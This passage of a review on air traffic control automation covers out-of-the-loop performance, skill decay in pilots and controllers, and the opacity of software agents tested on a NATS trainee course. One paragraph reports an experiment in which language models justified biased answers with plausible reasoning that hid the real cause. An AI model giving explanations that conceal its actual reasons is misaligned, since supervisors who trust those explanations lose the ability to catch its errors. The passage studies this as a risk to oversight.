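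The most quoted result is that the harm begins when automation crosses from analysing information to choosing actions. When the analysts took only the six experiments that crossed this line, the average for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the average for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They advised designers who are worried about takeovers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. Among the tools described earlier, the line would fall somewhere between a conflict warning and ARGOS proposing its best solution. LORD is hard to place because it works out which actions are safe but leaves the controller to choose one.

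The evidence for that advice is weaker than it seems. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey was an author of both. One of them, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describes the earlier evidence on degrees of automation as scarce and somewhat mixed. Sethumadhavan's experiment, also among the 18, found the sharpest loss of awareness at an earlier point, when software began to detect conflicts. Choosing actions may well be a real threshold, and the generation effect gives a reason to expect one, but a −0.90 from two experiments is weak evidence for it.

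An experiment with a simulated robotic arm shows this pattern. Wickens reports that participants at the University of Michigan used three camera views to move a load past obstacles, a difficult job for which astronauts train at length. Some steered by hand, some steered by hand with an orange line on the screen showing the correct path, and others had an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours with automation that never failed, then completed six trials with it. In the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, so the line led into a table, and the hazard warning also failed.

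When the automation was right, operators performed better with the line than under manual control, and better still with the autopilot. When it was wrong, the autopilot group did worst, and the group with the line did little worse than the group steering by hand. Part of this difference was built into the task, because with the autopilot on, the arm would hit the table if the operator did nothing, whereas an operator steering by hand had to move it there. Similarly, when air traffic software issues its own clearances, a wrong one takes effect unless somebody stops it, whereas wrong advice has no effect until somebody acts on it.

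### The objection from realistic work

Students took part in all but four of the 18 pooled experiments. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) had already warned that what was known about automation's effects on people came mostly from cockpits, with some from factories, and might not all apply to air traffic control. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether the pooled findings held for licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator of a power plant control room.

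The crews carried out realistic procedures with varying amounts of help from software. Their awareness rose as the help increased, although according to the lumberjack account it should have fallen. Jamieson and Skraaning also found no sign of the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure, and they advised designers to be cautious about extending predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

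Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested their claim. The software guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and the "failure" was a valve that did not close. The software was still working. Software that helps people manage faults might well improve their handling of a faulty valve, but that shows little about what happens when the software itself stops or gives bad instructions. This objection seems decisive to me for air traffic control, where the fear is that the software will fail.

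The reply also disputed how the study measured awareness. The crews had rated which plant readings mattered most at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and an operator who takes over needs to know whether it is open. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failures, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given this little weight.

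In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their disagreement with Wickens and colleagues is partly about method. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody can use average laboratory results to deduce how people will perform in a control room. They preferred to base design principles on studies of complex work itself. Wickens and colleagues accept that such studies are scarce and say the question remains open for real workplaces.

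By 2024 researchers had turned to debating what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification based on the visible symptoms of design problems. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed another, with four main classes based on how people and automation interact. Classifying failures is useful groundwork, since a frozen screen, a missed conflict and a wrong clearance make different demands on a controller. But it does not settle whether more automation makes professionals worse at taking over, which is still in dispute in 2026. A fair test would put licensed controllers in realistic traffic with several degrees of automation, then make the software fail.

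The doubt is about the effect of different degrees of automation. There is better evidence that professionals can be worse off when an aid fails than if they had never had it, because Metzger and Parasuraman found this in experienced controllers. Oddly, the meta-analysis scored their experiment as showing no effect on any measure, possibly because it merged several results from each study into one ranking.

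### Why rare failures are hard to catch

Suppose software makes one clearance decision a minute and one decision in a million is wrong. A controller who supervises it for 1,500 hours a year sees 90,000 decisions, so a wrong one comes up about every eleven years. If checking a decision takes five seconds, the controller spends nearly 1,400 hours on checks for each error. Until an error comes up, a controller who skips some checks sees no bad result.

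Wickens uses a model of where people look that makes the same point. The chance of looking at a part of the display goes up with its salience (how much it stands out), with the expectancy that something there will change and with the value of noticing the change. It goes down with the effort of moving the eyes there:

chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Noticing a wrong clearance has high value, since missing it could be disastrous. But a wrong clearance looks like any other, so its salience is low, and after years of correct ones the expectancy is close to zero. The model predicts that people will rarely look at a display off to one side that seldom changes, even if they know it is important. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching also means that even a controller who intends to check everything cannot keep it up for a shift.

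More reliable software can still be safer overall, even if controllers using it are more complacent. For example, if a tool makes ten errors a year and controllers miss 20% of them, two errors a year get through. A tool that makes one error a year lets through only 0.6 a year on average, even if controllers miss 60% of its errors. The comparison would change if the second tool's rare errors were much harder to recover from, or if service providers used its reliability to justify putting more aircraft in the sector.

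Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions do not prevent automation bias, so telling controllers that the software may fail is not enough. A warning changes what they believe about the software, but it does not increase their attention or help them remember decisions they never made.

The groups with more automation were slower to notice the second failure too, and their awareness was still poorer, although Sethumadhavan had expected the first failure to make participants more cautious. Wickens holds that people respond worst to the first failure because it is wholly unexpected, which implies that they respond better to later ones. Both can be true, since Sethumadhavan compared groups with each other. A first failure may have made everyone quicker and still left the heavily automated groups behind. Repeated exposure to failures in training may help more than a single failure.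 Manzey and two colleagues found in 2008 that this kind of training changes how people use a decision aid, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training.

Another approach is to keep the supervisor thinking about the traffic. Kim's 2019 thesis, *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, tested this with the Delft takeover task described earlier by asking participants questions about the traffic while they supervised the software. The questions significantly reduced the jump in workload when the automation stopped, but did not clearly make the participants' control safer or more efficient. Answering a question about an aircraft makes a person look at it, but does not require deciding what to do with it. Handing back control of some aircraft at intervals would require that decision, but would give up some of the automation's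 benefit.

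## How controllers' and pilots' skills fade without practice

Skills fade without use, which psychologists call skill decay. A controller who has lost track of the traffic can catch up by looking at the screen again, but this does not restore a lost skill. Someone who has not solved a conflict unaided for two years may know exactly where both aircraft are and still take too long to find a safe instruction.

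Researchers have studied how skills fade without practice mostly in laboratory volunteers, soldiers, medical staff and pilots, and hardly at all in air traffic controllers. How far their results apply to controllers depends on which skills controllers use and which of those software takes over.

### Which abilities each tool stops exercising

In the BAW123 and AEU666 example, the controller has to project both flight paths, see that they conflict and find a clearance that keeps the aircraft apart. The controller also has to decide whether this pair is more urgent than everything else in the sector, and agree any change of level with the next sector. A person can be good at some of these tasks and poor at others, and automation does not take over all of them at once.

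The Eurocontrol report *Impact of Automation on Future Controller Skill Requirements* (Voller and Low, 2004) describes a method for predicting which skills a new tool will affect. Voller and Low expected automation to require some new skills, such as finding information through menus, and to make others obsolete. For example, if a tool detected every conflict, controllers might only need to resolve them. The table below applies this reasoning to the tools described earlier.

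| Ability | Automation that reduces practice | Practice that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting flight paths | Path prediction | Double-checking the projections |
| Spotting conflicts | Conflict warnings | Looking for conflicts the tool may have missed |
| Solving conflicts | LORD, in part; ARGOS, when it proposes or carries out a solution | With LORD, choosing among the safe actions |
| Ordering tasks | ARGOS, when it runs the traffic itself | All of it, as long as the controller gives the clearances |
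| Coordinating with other sectors | Automatic handovers | Agreements about unusual flights |

The table lists lost opportunities to practise, but nobody has measured how much each one reduces ability. Voller and Low compared their method's predictions for one technology, text messages between controllers and aircraft, with what controllers said after a trial. The predictions matched the controllers' opinions fairly well, but the comparison did not include their performance. It is also risky to call a skill "obsolete" when a controller will need it again as soon as the tool fails.

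### How fast unused skills decline

The most cited estimate comes from Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, who collected 189 results from 53 articles and analysed 178 of them after removing outliers. For each result they compared performance at the end of training with performance after a period without practice:

d = (average after the gap − average at the end of training) / standard deviation

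A *d* of −1 means people score one standard deviation lower after the gap. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do better than only about 16% of people fresh from training.

The average loss ranged from almost nothing immediately after training to −1.4 after more than a year. Tasks that depend on perception, problem solving and decisions lost more than physical tasks (−1.15 against −0.75). The larger loss is more relevant to controllers, because every ability in the table above is mainly mental.

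How fast the loss happens is much less certain. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results. More than half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three came from gaps of more than a year. The loss did not grow steadily with time. It averaged −1.01 after one to seven days but −0.65 after one to three months. The figures for each interval came from different people doing different tasks, so they do not show how any one skill declines. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, an analysis of 111 results from research closer to workplace training, found a smaller average loss of −0.38 and no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap.

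The newest and largest analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), used 1,344 results from 457 reports, many of them with longer gaps. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. At those rates, people lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months.

However, a controller would probably not lose half their skill in six months. The 2025 analysis covers skills with a motor component. Tatel's 2023 dissertation on nearly the same set of results, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, excluded tasks whose only output is speech, which is how most controllers give their clearances. Experienced controllers have also practised for years after first becoming proficient. Arthur and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, say that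 such extra practice is apparently the most important influence on how well people retain a skill, although too few of the studies they analysed varied it for them to test this properly.

### Recent practice and long experience

Airline pilots are a better comparison than laboratory volunteers. They are experienced professionals who still work every week, but automation does much of what they once did by hand.

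Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator just after their regular licence check. With one engine shut down and the automatic flying aids switched off, they had to follow a radio beam down towards the runway in a crosswind. Cloud then hid the runway and forced them to climb away. None had failed the licence check, but examiners judged that 22% handled the aircraft tolerably and notably worse than the rest.

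The number of approaches the pilots had flown by hand in the past month, which averaged three, predicted how steadily they held their speed (r = −0.44, after allowing for total flying hours). It accounted for about a fifth of the remaining differences between pilots. Total flying hours did not predict how well they flew.

Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than practice over a whole career, but the support for this is mixed. He reported twelve statistically significant links with recent practice and six with career-long manual flying, but the published p-values show that he used a more lenient, one-sided test for recent practice. With a two-sided test for both, five links with recent practice would remain significant, against six for career-long flying. However, the link between recent practice and speed control would still be significant, and career-long manual flying had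 no significant link with how accurately pilots kept to their speed or path.

A larger experiment supports the conclusion better. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots land several times as often as long-haul pilots, so the airline's two fleets offered a natural comparison:

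| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Average landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. A pilot's fleet predicted accuracy better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

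The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots the larger A340, so the aircraft may explain part of the difference. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same flights, acknowledges this but points out that Airbus designed the two types to handle alike. Both fleets were highly automated, so the comparison is better evidence about infrequent practice than about automation.

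Twenty years of experience may protect a controller's skills less than expected if the controller has done little manual work in the last few months. But steering an aircraft along a beam takes fine-motor skill, which controllers hardly use, so findings about that task may not apply to them.

### Thinking skills fade more than hand-flying

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested both kinds of skill in the same pilots. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from U.S. airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator at NASA. A copilot who worked for the experimenters carried out any tasks the pilots delegated but gave no advice.

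The pilots controlled the aircraft reasonably well by hand, although only two of them said they ever practised without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. On arrival, they missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 15% of cases without these aids and in 8% with the autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found worse performance among 30 airline pilots, whose basic instrument flying without automation fell below the standard for an airline licence. The results may differ partly because Casner and colleagues were more lenient, counting an altitude error only when it exceeded 300 feet.

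The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. They had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally stores the route and follows it. All 16 had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Only one got through the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two miles or more, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum height. They lost track of where they were and what had to happen next, though nearly all of them still knew how to tune the beacons. Controllers do similar thinking when they project flight paths and order tasks.

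The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and twelve followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off. When all the speed readings became false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Pilots who said their airline's training sometimes included puzzling readings did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

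About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. While the computer navigated, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who don't follow what the computer is doing gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. If so, a controller who thinks through each of the software's decisions would keep more skill than one who only watches for alarms, but few people can do this for a whole shift.

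The study measured wandering thoughts and errors in the same sessions, so some pilots may concentrate badly without having lost any skill. It also had no earlier scores to show that the pilots had ever navigated better. Mengelkoch and colleagues did compare earlier and later performance in 1971, when they trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still scanned instruments and handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had declined significantly.

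The evidence that mental skills fade more easily than manual ones is therefore fairly good, since it comes from laboratory tasks, a before-and-after test and working pilots. It suggests that controllers are more at risk of losing their skills than pilots, whose hand-flying at least holds up well.

### Few measurements of controllers

In 1998, the National Research Council panel considered the size of controllers' skill loss an open question. It asked for studies of how response times depend on skill, and for safety models that include the possible loss of skill as controllers move to higher levels of automation.

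The size of the loss is still not well known. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, by ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, describes a preliminary study of ways to measure skill decay in controllers directly. Five military controllers handled a complex approach task in a simulator and guided an aircraft towards the runway by radar. Five people are too few to estimate how fast controllers lose their skills.

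No study appears to have tested how well licensed controllers worked without a tool before their centre introduced it, and again after they had used it for some years. Such a study would not be difficult in principle, because controllers already train in simulators. Without one, nobody can say whether ten years of conflict warnings have made controllers at a modern centre slower at finding conflicts themselves, or by how much.

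### The traffic collapse of 2020 and 2021

Controllers lost much of their practice during the pandemic, though not because of new automation. By 31 March 2020, Vink was already reviewing research for the Austrian service provider on when and how time out of practice affects performance, in *The risk of Skill Degradation during the Covid-19 Crisis for Austro Control* (2020). The *Safety Issue Report* (2021) from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, treated skills and knowledge lost through lack of recent practice as a safety issue for the whole industry. NATS's *Getting ready for regeneration* (2021) describes anxiety about fading skills among controllers and pilots who had been on furlough for a year or more.

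Controllers noticed the problem too. One controller in Shorrock's *Learning from Everyday Work in Aviation* compared a controller's competence to an athlete's fitness, which disappears much faster than it builds up. In a survey of 56 controllers at three airports in one European country, 78% agreed to some degree that their skills may have declined since the pandemic began. Similarly, 77% of the pilots in Ebbatson's survey said that flying highly automated aircraft had weakened their manual flying. These answers show that professionals feel their skills have faded, but people can lose confidence without losing skill, or the reverse.

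Light traffic and automation also reduce different kinds of practice. A controller with five aircraft instead of fifteen still projects their paths, looks for conflicts and speaks every clearance, though less often and with easier problems. If software issued the clearances, a controller could watch fifteen aircraft all day without doing any of this. In 2020, controllers mostly lost practice with heavy traffic. According to EASA's guidance on the recovery, they no longer needed to put aircraft into holding patterns, where arrivals circle while they wait to land, and they worked for long periods with several sectors combined into one.

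Service providers could also see that traffic would return after the pandemic and could retrain controllers beforehand, whereas software can fail without warning at the busiest hour. Supervising full automation for the same length of time would therefore probably erode controllers' skills more than the pandemic did. A tool that only gives warnings would erode them less than the pandemic did, since furloughed controllers did not work at all.

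### Whether manual skill helps catch failures

Fading manual skill matters more if supervisors rely on it to catch the software's mistakes than if they rely on something else, such as alertness. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, tested whether manual skill helps. Participants first judged whether pairs of aircraft were in conflict by estimating when each would reach the point where their paths crossed. They then supervised software that partly or fully detected and resolved conflicts in a simulated sector, and had to step in when it failed. Those who were better at judging conflicts by hand intervened faster and more accurately.

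This supports Bainbridge's view that a supervisor needs the skills of the job being supervised. However, much of the variation between participants was unrelated to manual skill. The experiment also compared different people instead of following the same people as they lost practice, so a general talent for the work could explain good results on both tasks. Researchers could test whether practice itself helps by giving a randomly chosen group extra manual training and seeing whether that group catches more failures.

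Medicine has the closest thing to a measurement of professionals' skill before and after automation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After several clinics introduced AI to help detect adenomas, doctors found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI, down from 28.4% before its introduction, a fall of about a fifth.

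The colonoscopy AI is more like a conflict warning than like ARGOS, because the doctor still handles the camera and makes every decision. If the doctors really lost skill, even a tool at the bottom of the ten-level scale can weaken the ability it assists. But the study was observational. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have been different, or the doctors may have made less effort when they knew the AI was off. Reduced effort would be closer to complacency than to skill decay, and might disappear once the doctors knew they had to manage alone.

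Gan and Gan (September 2026) conclude that researchers in medicine and aviation have not yet isolated the link between a change in practice and later unaided performance. They propose following workers over time and comparing records of what the workers practised with repeated tests of their unaided performance.

### Skills that nobody learned in the first place

All these studies concern people who had once learned to do the job by hand. Bainbridge worried about their successors, who would never have learned to. In *Maintaining basic skills while managing change* (2014), McKenney, an airline captain writing for controllers and pilots, says that some people already at work who seem to have lost a skill may never have developed it properly, because their instructors were inexperienced or their course gave them too few repetitions.

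A single test score doesn't show whether a skill has faded or was never learned. A controller who mastered conflict resolution ten years ago and one who has only ever approved the software's solutions might get the same poor score today, but the first may need a short refresher and the second the whole course. Tatel warns that people relearn a skill during the test, which can hide how much they had lost. Even the controller who once mastered the skill would be at a disadvantage when taking over from failed software, because they would have to get the first conflict right before any relearning could help.

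The studies of pilots give two reasons to take Bainbridge's worry seriously. Casner and colleagues caution that hand-flying survived in their pilots because earlier training had made it almost automatic, and that the finding may not hold if airlines cut back that training. Ebbatson's sample included captains who had started out on airliners with little automation, such as the Boeing 707, but that experience did not keep their skills sharp without recent practice. Unless someone deliberately provides both the early training and the practice, later generations will have neither.

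Trainees may also learn less when they have a good tool. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance affected how people learned to use a programming library, and the results varied with how they used the AI. There seems to be no comparable experiment on trainee controllers who learn with conflict warnings or suggested solutions switched on.

Maastricht's plan for ARGOS could make it harder to train new controllers. If software handles all the simple traffic, people will work only on the complex traffic. That suits experienced controllers, but simple traffic gives beginners time to make a plan, see how it turns out and correct it. Simulators can supply as much simple traffic as needed, but courses would be longer. The instructors will also need to know how to control it by hand, and within a generation they too may have learned the job with the software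 running.

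## When the controller cannot see why the system acts

A controller with full skill and a good picture of the traffic can still struggle to take over if nothing shows what the software was trying to do or whether it is working properly. This problem, called opacity, has several causes, and each needs its own remedy.

### Hidden reasons, hidden failures and withheld evidence

Suppose software is controlling BAW123 and AEU666 and has kept BAW123 level for several minutes, although the levels above look free. It may be waiting for AEU666 to pass, or saving the next level for a third aircraft that has not yet entered the sector. A controller who takes over without knowing the reason may tell BAW123 to climb, putting it in the third aircraft's path.

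The software may have a fault or be working in conditions its designers did not plan for. For example, if it has lost its wind data and is using an old forecast, its predictions will be wrong while the screen looks normal. Explaining its reasons would not reveal the problem, because they would make sense if the old forecast were right. In 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crew faced a hidden failure when software they had never heard of kept pushing the plane's nose down.

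The developers may have tested many times how the software behaves without wind data. But if the controllers who use it, their union and the legislators who fund it never see the results, as may happen, they have only the developers' word that the software is safe.

Explanations help when people cannot see a system's reasons, and so does a design they can follow. Hidden failures call for alarms and for software that checks its own inputs. Only disclosure helps when evidence is withheld. A system can avoid one of these problems and still have another. For example, people can see why a short program with published rules acts, but it can still keep using a frozen radar picture without anybody noticing.

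### Judging a decision by how it looks

A controller who cannot see the system's reasons is less able to supervise it. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that a person supervising an automated system has "an impossible task". They cannot check a faster machine's decisions as it makes them, only whether the results look acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule it.

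Computers have become much faster since then. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes an algorithm from Delft that finds a conflict-free path for an aircraft through a Dutch sector in an average of 3.2 milliseconds. In the five seconds a controller might spend checking one path, the algorithm could compute more than 1,500. Zou and colleagues designed its search to be easy for a person to trace step by step, but nobody could trace every search while controlling traffic.

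A supervisor who judges a plan by its appearance can still catch a clearance that points two aircraft at each other. But the supervisor may also reject a sound plan because it looks odd, or accept a fragile one because nothing has gone wrong yet. A British project has examples of both mistakes.

### Two agents on a trainee course

Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has built a simulation of British airspace in which software agents can control traffic. Carvell and colleagues adapted the NATS course for new controllers so that agents could take it, and in 2025 they put two prototypes through the final exercises.

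The Hawk agent follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, training material and instructors' comments. A decision tree picks the rule that applies. Some rules keep aircraft apart, and others shorten their routes or get them to cruising level sooner. The other agent, Falcon, uses an optimising program instead of such rules. It represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and levels, and the program repeatedly varies the plans and moves towards those that score best for safety and efficiency.

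In each round of testing, an agent controlled three half-hour exercises that the project had held back from practice. An instructor watched each run, graded the agent on a four-step scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and gave written reasons. A separate assessor then read the reports and gave an overall verdict on each competency. There was no pass mark. An agent was unlikely to fail for small, isolated errors but could fail for a pattern of errors.

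| Judged satisfactory? | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A candidate has to be satisfactory in everything, so neither agent passed. The test was also easier than the one human trainees face. The agents sent clearances through a software interface instead of speaking to pilots, the agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance, and nobody graded communication or human factors.

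Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit from the sector a condition that every plan had to meet. It did worse on controlling because it tended to look for highly optimised paths, whereas instructors teach orderly, repeatable methods. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, from the same project, explains that this is hard to fix because controllers expect standard flows, tidy headings and manoeuvres that look natural, and those preferences are extremely difficult to turn into a score for an optimiser to maximise. The resulting paths can satisfy every mathematical condition and still look erratic, and they are harder to put into standard radio phrases.

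A controller who recognises a standard manoeuvre halfway through can guess what should come next and finish it if the software stops. If the software stops during one of Falcon's paths, the controller may have to start again with a new plan.

Hawk's behaviour was easier to understand. In January the assessor wrote that the agent seemed aware of conflicting traffic but that its plans were short-term and did not always take in the bigger picture. The developers changed its rules so that it identified conflicts sooner and positioned aircraft in advance, and in August the assessor could see this planning in the aircraft's positions. Coordination also improved. In January Hawk had failed three times to get an aircraft to its agreed exit level, once by so much that two sectors above were involved, but in August every aircraft left at the right level.

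Both agents failed on safety, although neither lost separation between aircraft. The assessor found multiple situations in which Falcon had not ensured separation. For Hawk, the comments list six such failures in an hour and a half of controlling, and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk gave before the headings that should have protected the aircraft.

The instructors could find these failures only by asking what would have happened if a pilot had responded late, the wind had changed or the radio had failed. A supervisor who checked only that aircraft were staying 5 miles apart would have found nothing wrong. Hawk worked from explicit rules and still failed, so readable reasons do not make a decision safe. The rules did give the developers something specific to correct, and the developers had improved three of the four grades in seven months.

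Supervision by appearance also depends on supervisors agreeing about what good control looks like. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between the instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The instructors agreed as much about the agents as about the trainees. This agreement is far better than chance, but these were experts who could give each run their full attention, while a controller on shift would have to judge each clearance in seconds.

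### Agents that learn, and agents that explain themselves

Neither Hawk nor Falcon learned its method from data. Much recent research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in a simulator and gradually comes to favour those that earn a reward. A neural network stores what the agent learns as numbers, so nobody can look up the rule behind a turn. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* adds that such agents often make many tiny changes to heading or speed, which would swamp pilots with instructions. One remedy is to combine the small changes into a single instruction. The agents also usually train in simplified airspace, so good results there may not carry over to a real sector.

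Researchers have tried to make learned agents easier to understand. Zou and colleagues describe one technique that splits the agent's reward into separate, meaningful parts. A display could then show, for example, that a turn scored well for separation but badly for delay. Zou and colleagues still expect a long wait before machine learning can be used in operational control rooms.

Language models seem to offer an easier way to show controllers why a system acts, because they can produce explanations in ordinary English. In 2024 Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun connected language models to a traffic simulator and had them resolve conflicts without human help. The best version solved all but one of 120 scenarios, each with up to four aircraft, and the models also produced written descriptions of the traffic and their strategies. The success rate measured only whether the conflicts were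 resolved. Hawk and Falcon would have done well on that measure too, since their weakness was in what might have happened next.

A system's written explanation may also not give the real reason for its action. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to answer A on new questions, and they justified their wrong answers with plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. If a fluent explanation of why BAW123 should stay level is wrong, a controller who reads it and stops checking could be worse off than one who reads no explanation.

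Carvell and colleagues report no grades for a learned agent or a language model, but they plan to test further agents on the course once those agents are mature. One is Mallard, the subject of *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, which is designed to combine readable rules with an optimiser's ability to plan ahead. Mallard picks from a ranked list of manoeuvres that controllers already use, and it links each clearance to its manoeuvre and the condition that triggers it. A controller could therefore look up that a turn will be issued once two aircraft are more than 5 miles apart.

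Before giving a clearance, Mallard simulates the next hour with different winds, slow pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact. That last check is close to what the NATS instructors mean by ensured separation. The design depends on airspace where aircraft follow fixed parallel lanes, which leaves far fewer choices to search. So far the evidence consists of first tests in simplified scenarios and preliminary walkthroughs with British controllers, who found that Mallard's behaviour matched expert reasoning.

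### How controllers manage imperfect tools

Controllers already work with software that is sometimes wrong, and have ways of coping. For *Trustworthy AI* (2025), Procter and Rouncefield interviewed 12 British controllers, for an average of about an hour each, as well as instructors. One controller described a tool that, when an aircraft was about to climb, flagged many possible conflicts, at least half of which "were never conflicts". The skill lay in weeding these out. Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" and that the rest called for some caution, because "I've been caught out here before".

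Controllers know where a tool is dependable and where it is not, and they keep adjusting this judgment as they use it. Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge a map of "trust contours". In their 2026 study, they add that controllers check a doubtful result by thinking about how the tool works and comparing the result with what their other tools show. Different watches use the same equipment in somewhat different ways.

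Procter and Rouncefield conclude that AI tools need not be perfect to be useful, as long as controllers can recognise where they go wrong. This fairly describes how people use conflict warnings, but the faults in those warnings are unusually easy to learn. A controller sees many warnings and can usually tell within minutes that one was false, because the two aircraft pass well apart. If an agent made one bad decision in a million, its supervisor would have almost no chance to learn where it was unreliable. Checking the agent against other tools would also help less, since radar shows where aircraft are but not why an optimiser selected one plan over thousands of others.

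Learning to dismiss warnings is also risky, because a controller who expects half of them to be spurious may dismiss a real one. Interviews cannot show how often that happens, because they record only what controllers believe about their tools, and controllers may not know which problems they have missed.

Procter and Rouncefield want agents to behave transparently enough for controllers to learn their weak spots, and they want displays that help controllers judge in the moment how far to trust an agent. They argue that controllers should not have to do all the adapting.

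### When explanations help

One of the more encouraging results comes from the experiment Wickens describes, in which the height display limited the harm from bad advice. The display showed people the facts they needed to check the aid's advice, but did not explain how the aid had reached it.

LORD at Maastricht similarly shows the limits on safe headings and speeds instead of recommending one solution. Zou and colleagues write that studies have found such displays effective, largely because they are easy to interpret, but that controllers who use them do not necessarily work more efficiently and often miss the best solution. These drawbacks come from leaving the choice to a person, and the Delft algorithm is meant to reduce them by searching for efficient paths within the same kind of display.

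Zou and colleagues separate two meanings of "interpretable". Engineers can trace how the algorithm reached a path, but only a test with controllers could show whether they would understand it better, and the study did not include one. Zou and colleagues do cite earlier work in which traceable planners and their displays improved people's understanding. Many claims about transparent AI are made without this distinction. A programmer with a few hours can follow a log of every step in a search, but a controller with two minutes cannot use it.

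Another approach is to make the advice familiar. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested this on 16 professional controllers. The controllers first resolved conflicts in a simulator. Later they saw the same conflicts, disguised, with advice they believed came from the computer. Some of the advice was a replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different solution, which also worked. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster, though they still rejected some of them.

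This suggests that controllers may reject good advice because it differs from what they would have done, which would be a problem for an agent like Falcon. But all the advice in that experiment was sound, so greater acceptance did no harm. If software imitated a controller's style and then made a mistake, the mistake would look familiar too, which would make it easier to accept.

MAHALO, a European research project that ended in 2022, studied whether machine-learning advice should match the way a controller works or come with an explanation. It tested both approaches in simulations with Italian and Swedish controllers, whose reactions varied with the person and the traffic. As in the earlier experiment, the researchers mainly measured how controllers responded to the advice, which gives little indication of whether they would catch a mistake.

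Studies in other fields have tested whether explanations help people when a system's advice is sometimes wrong, and their results conflict. Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people manage several unmanned vehicles with a software agent that recommended plans, some of them wrong. When the agent also showed its reasoning and its uncertainty, people made better choices about which plans to use, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

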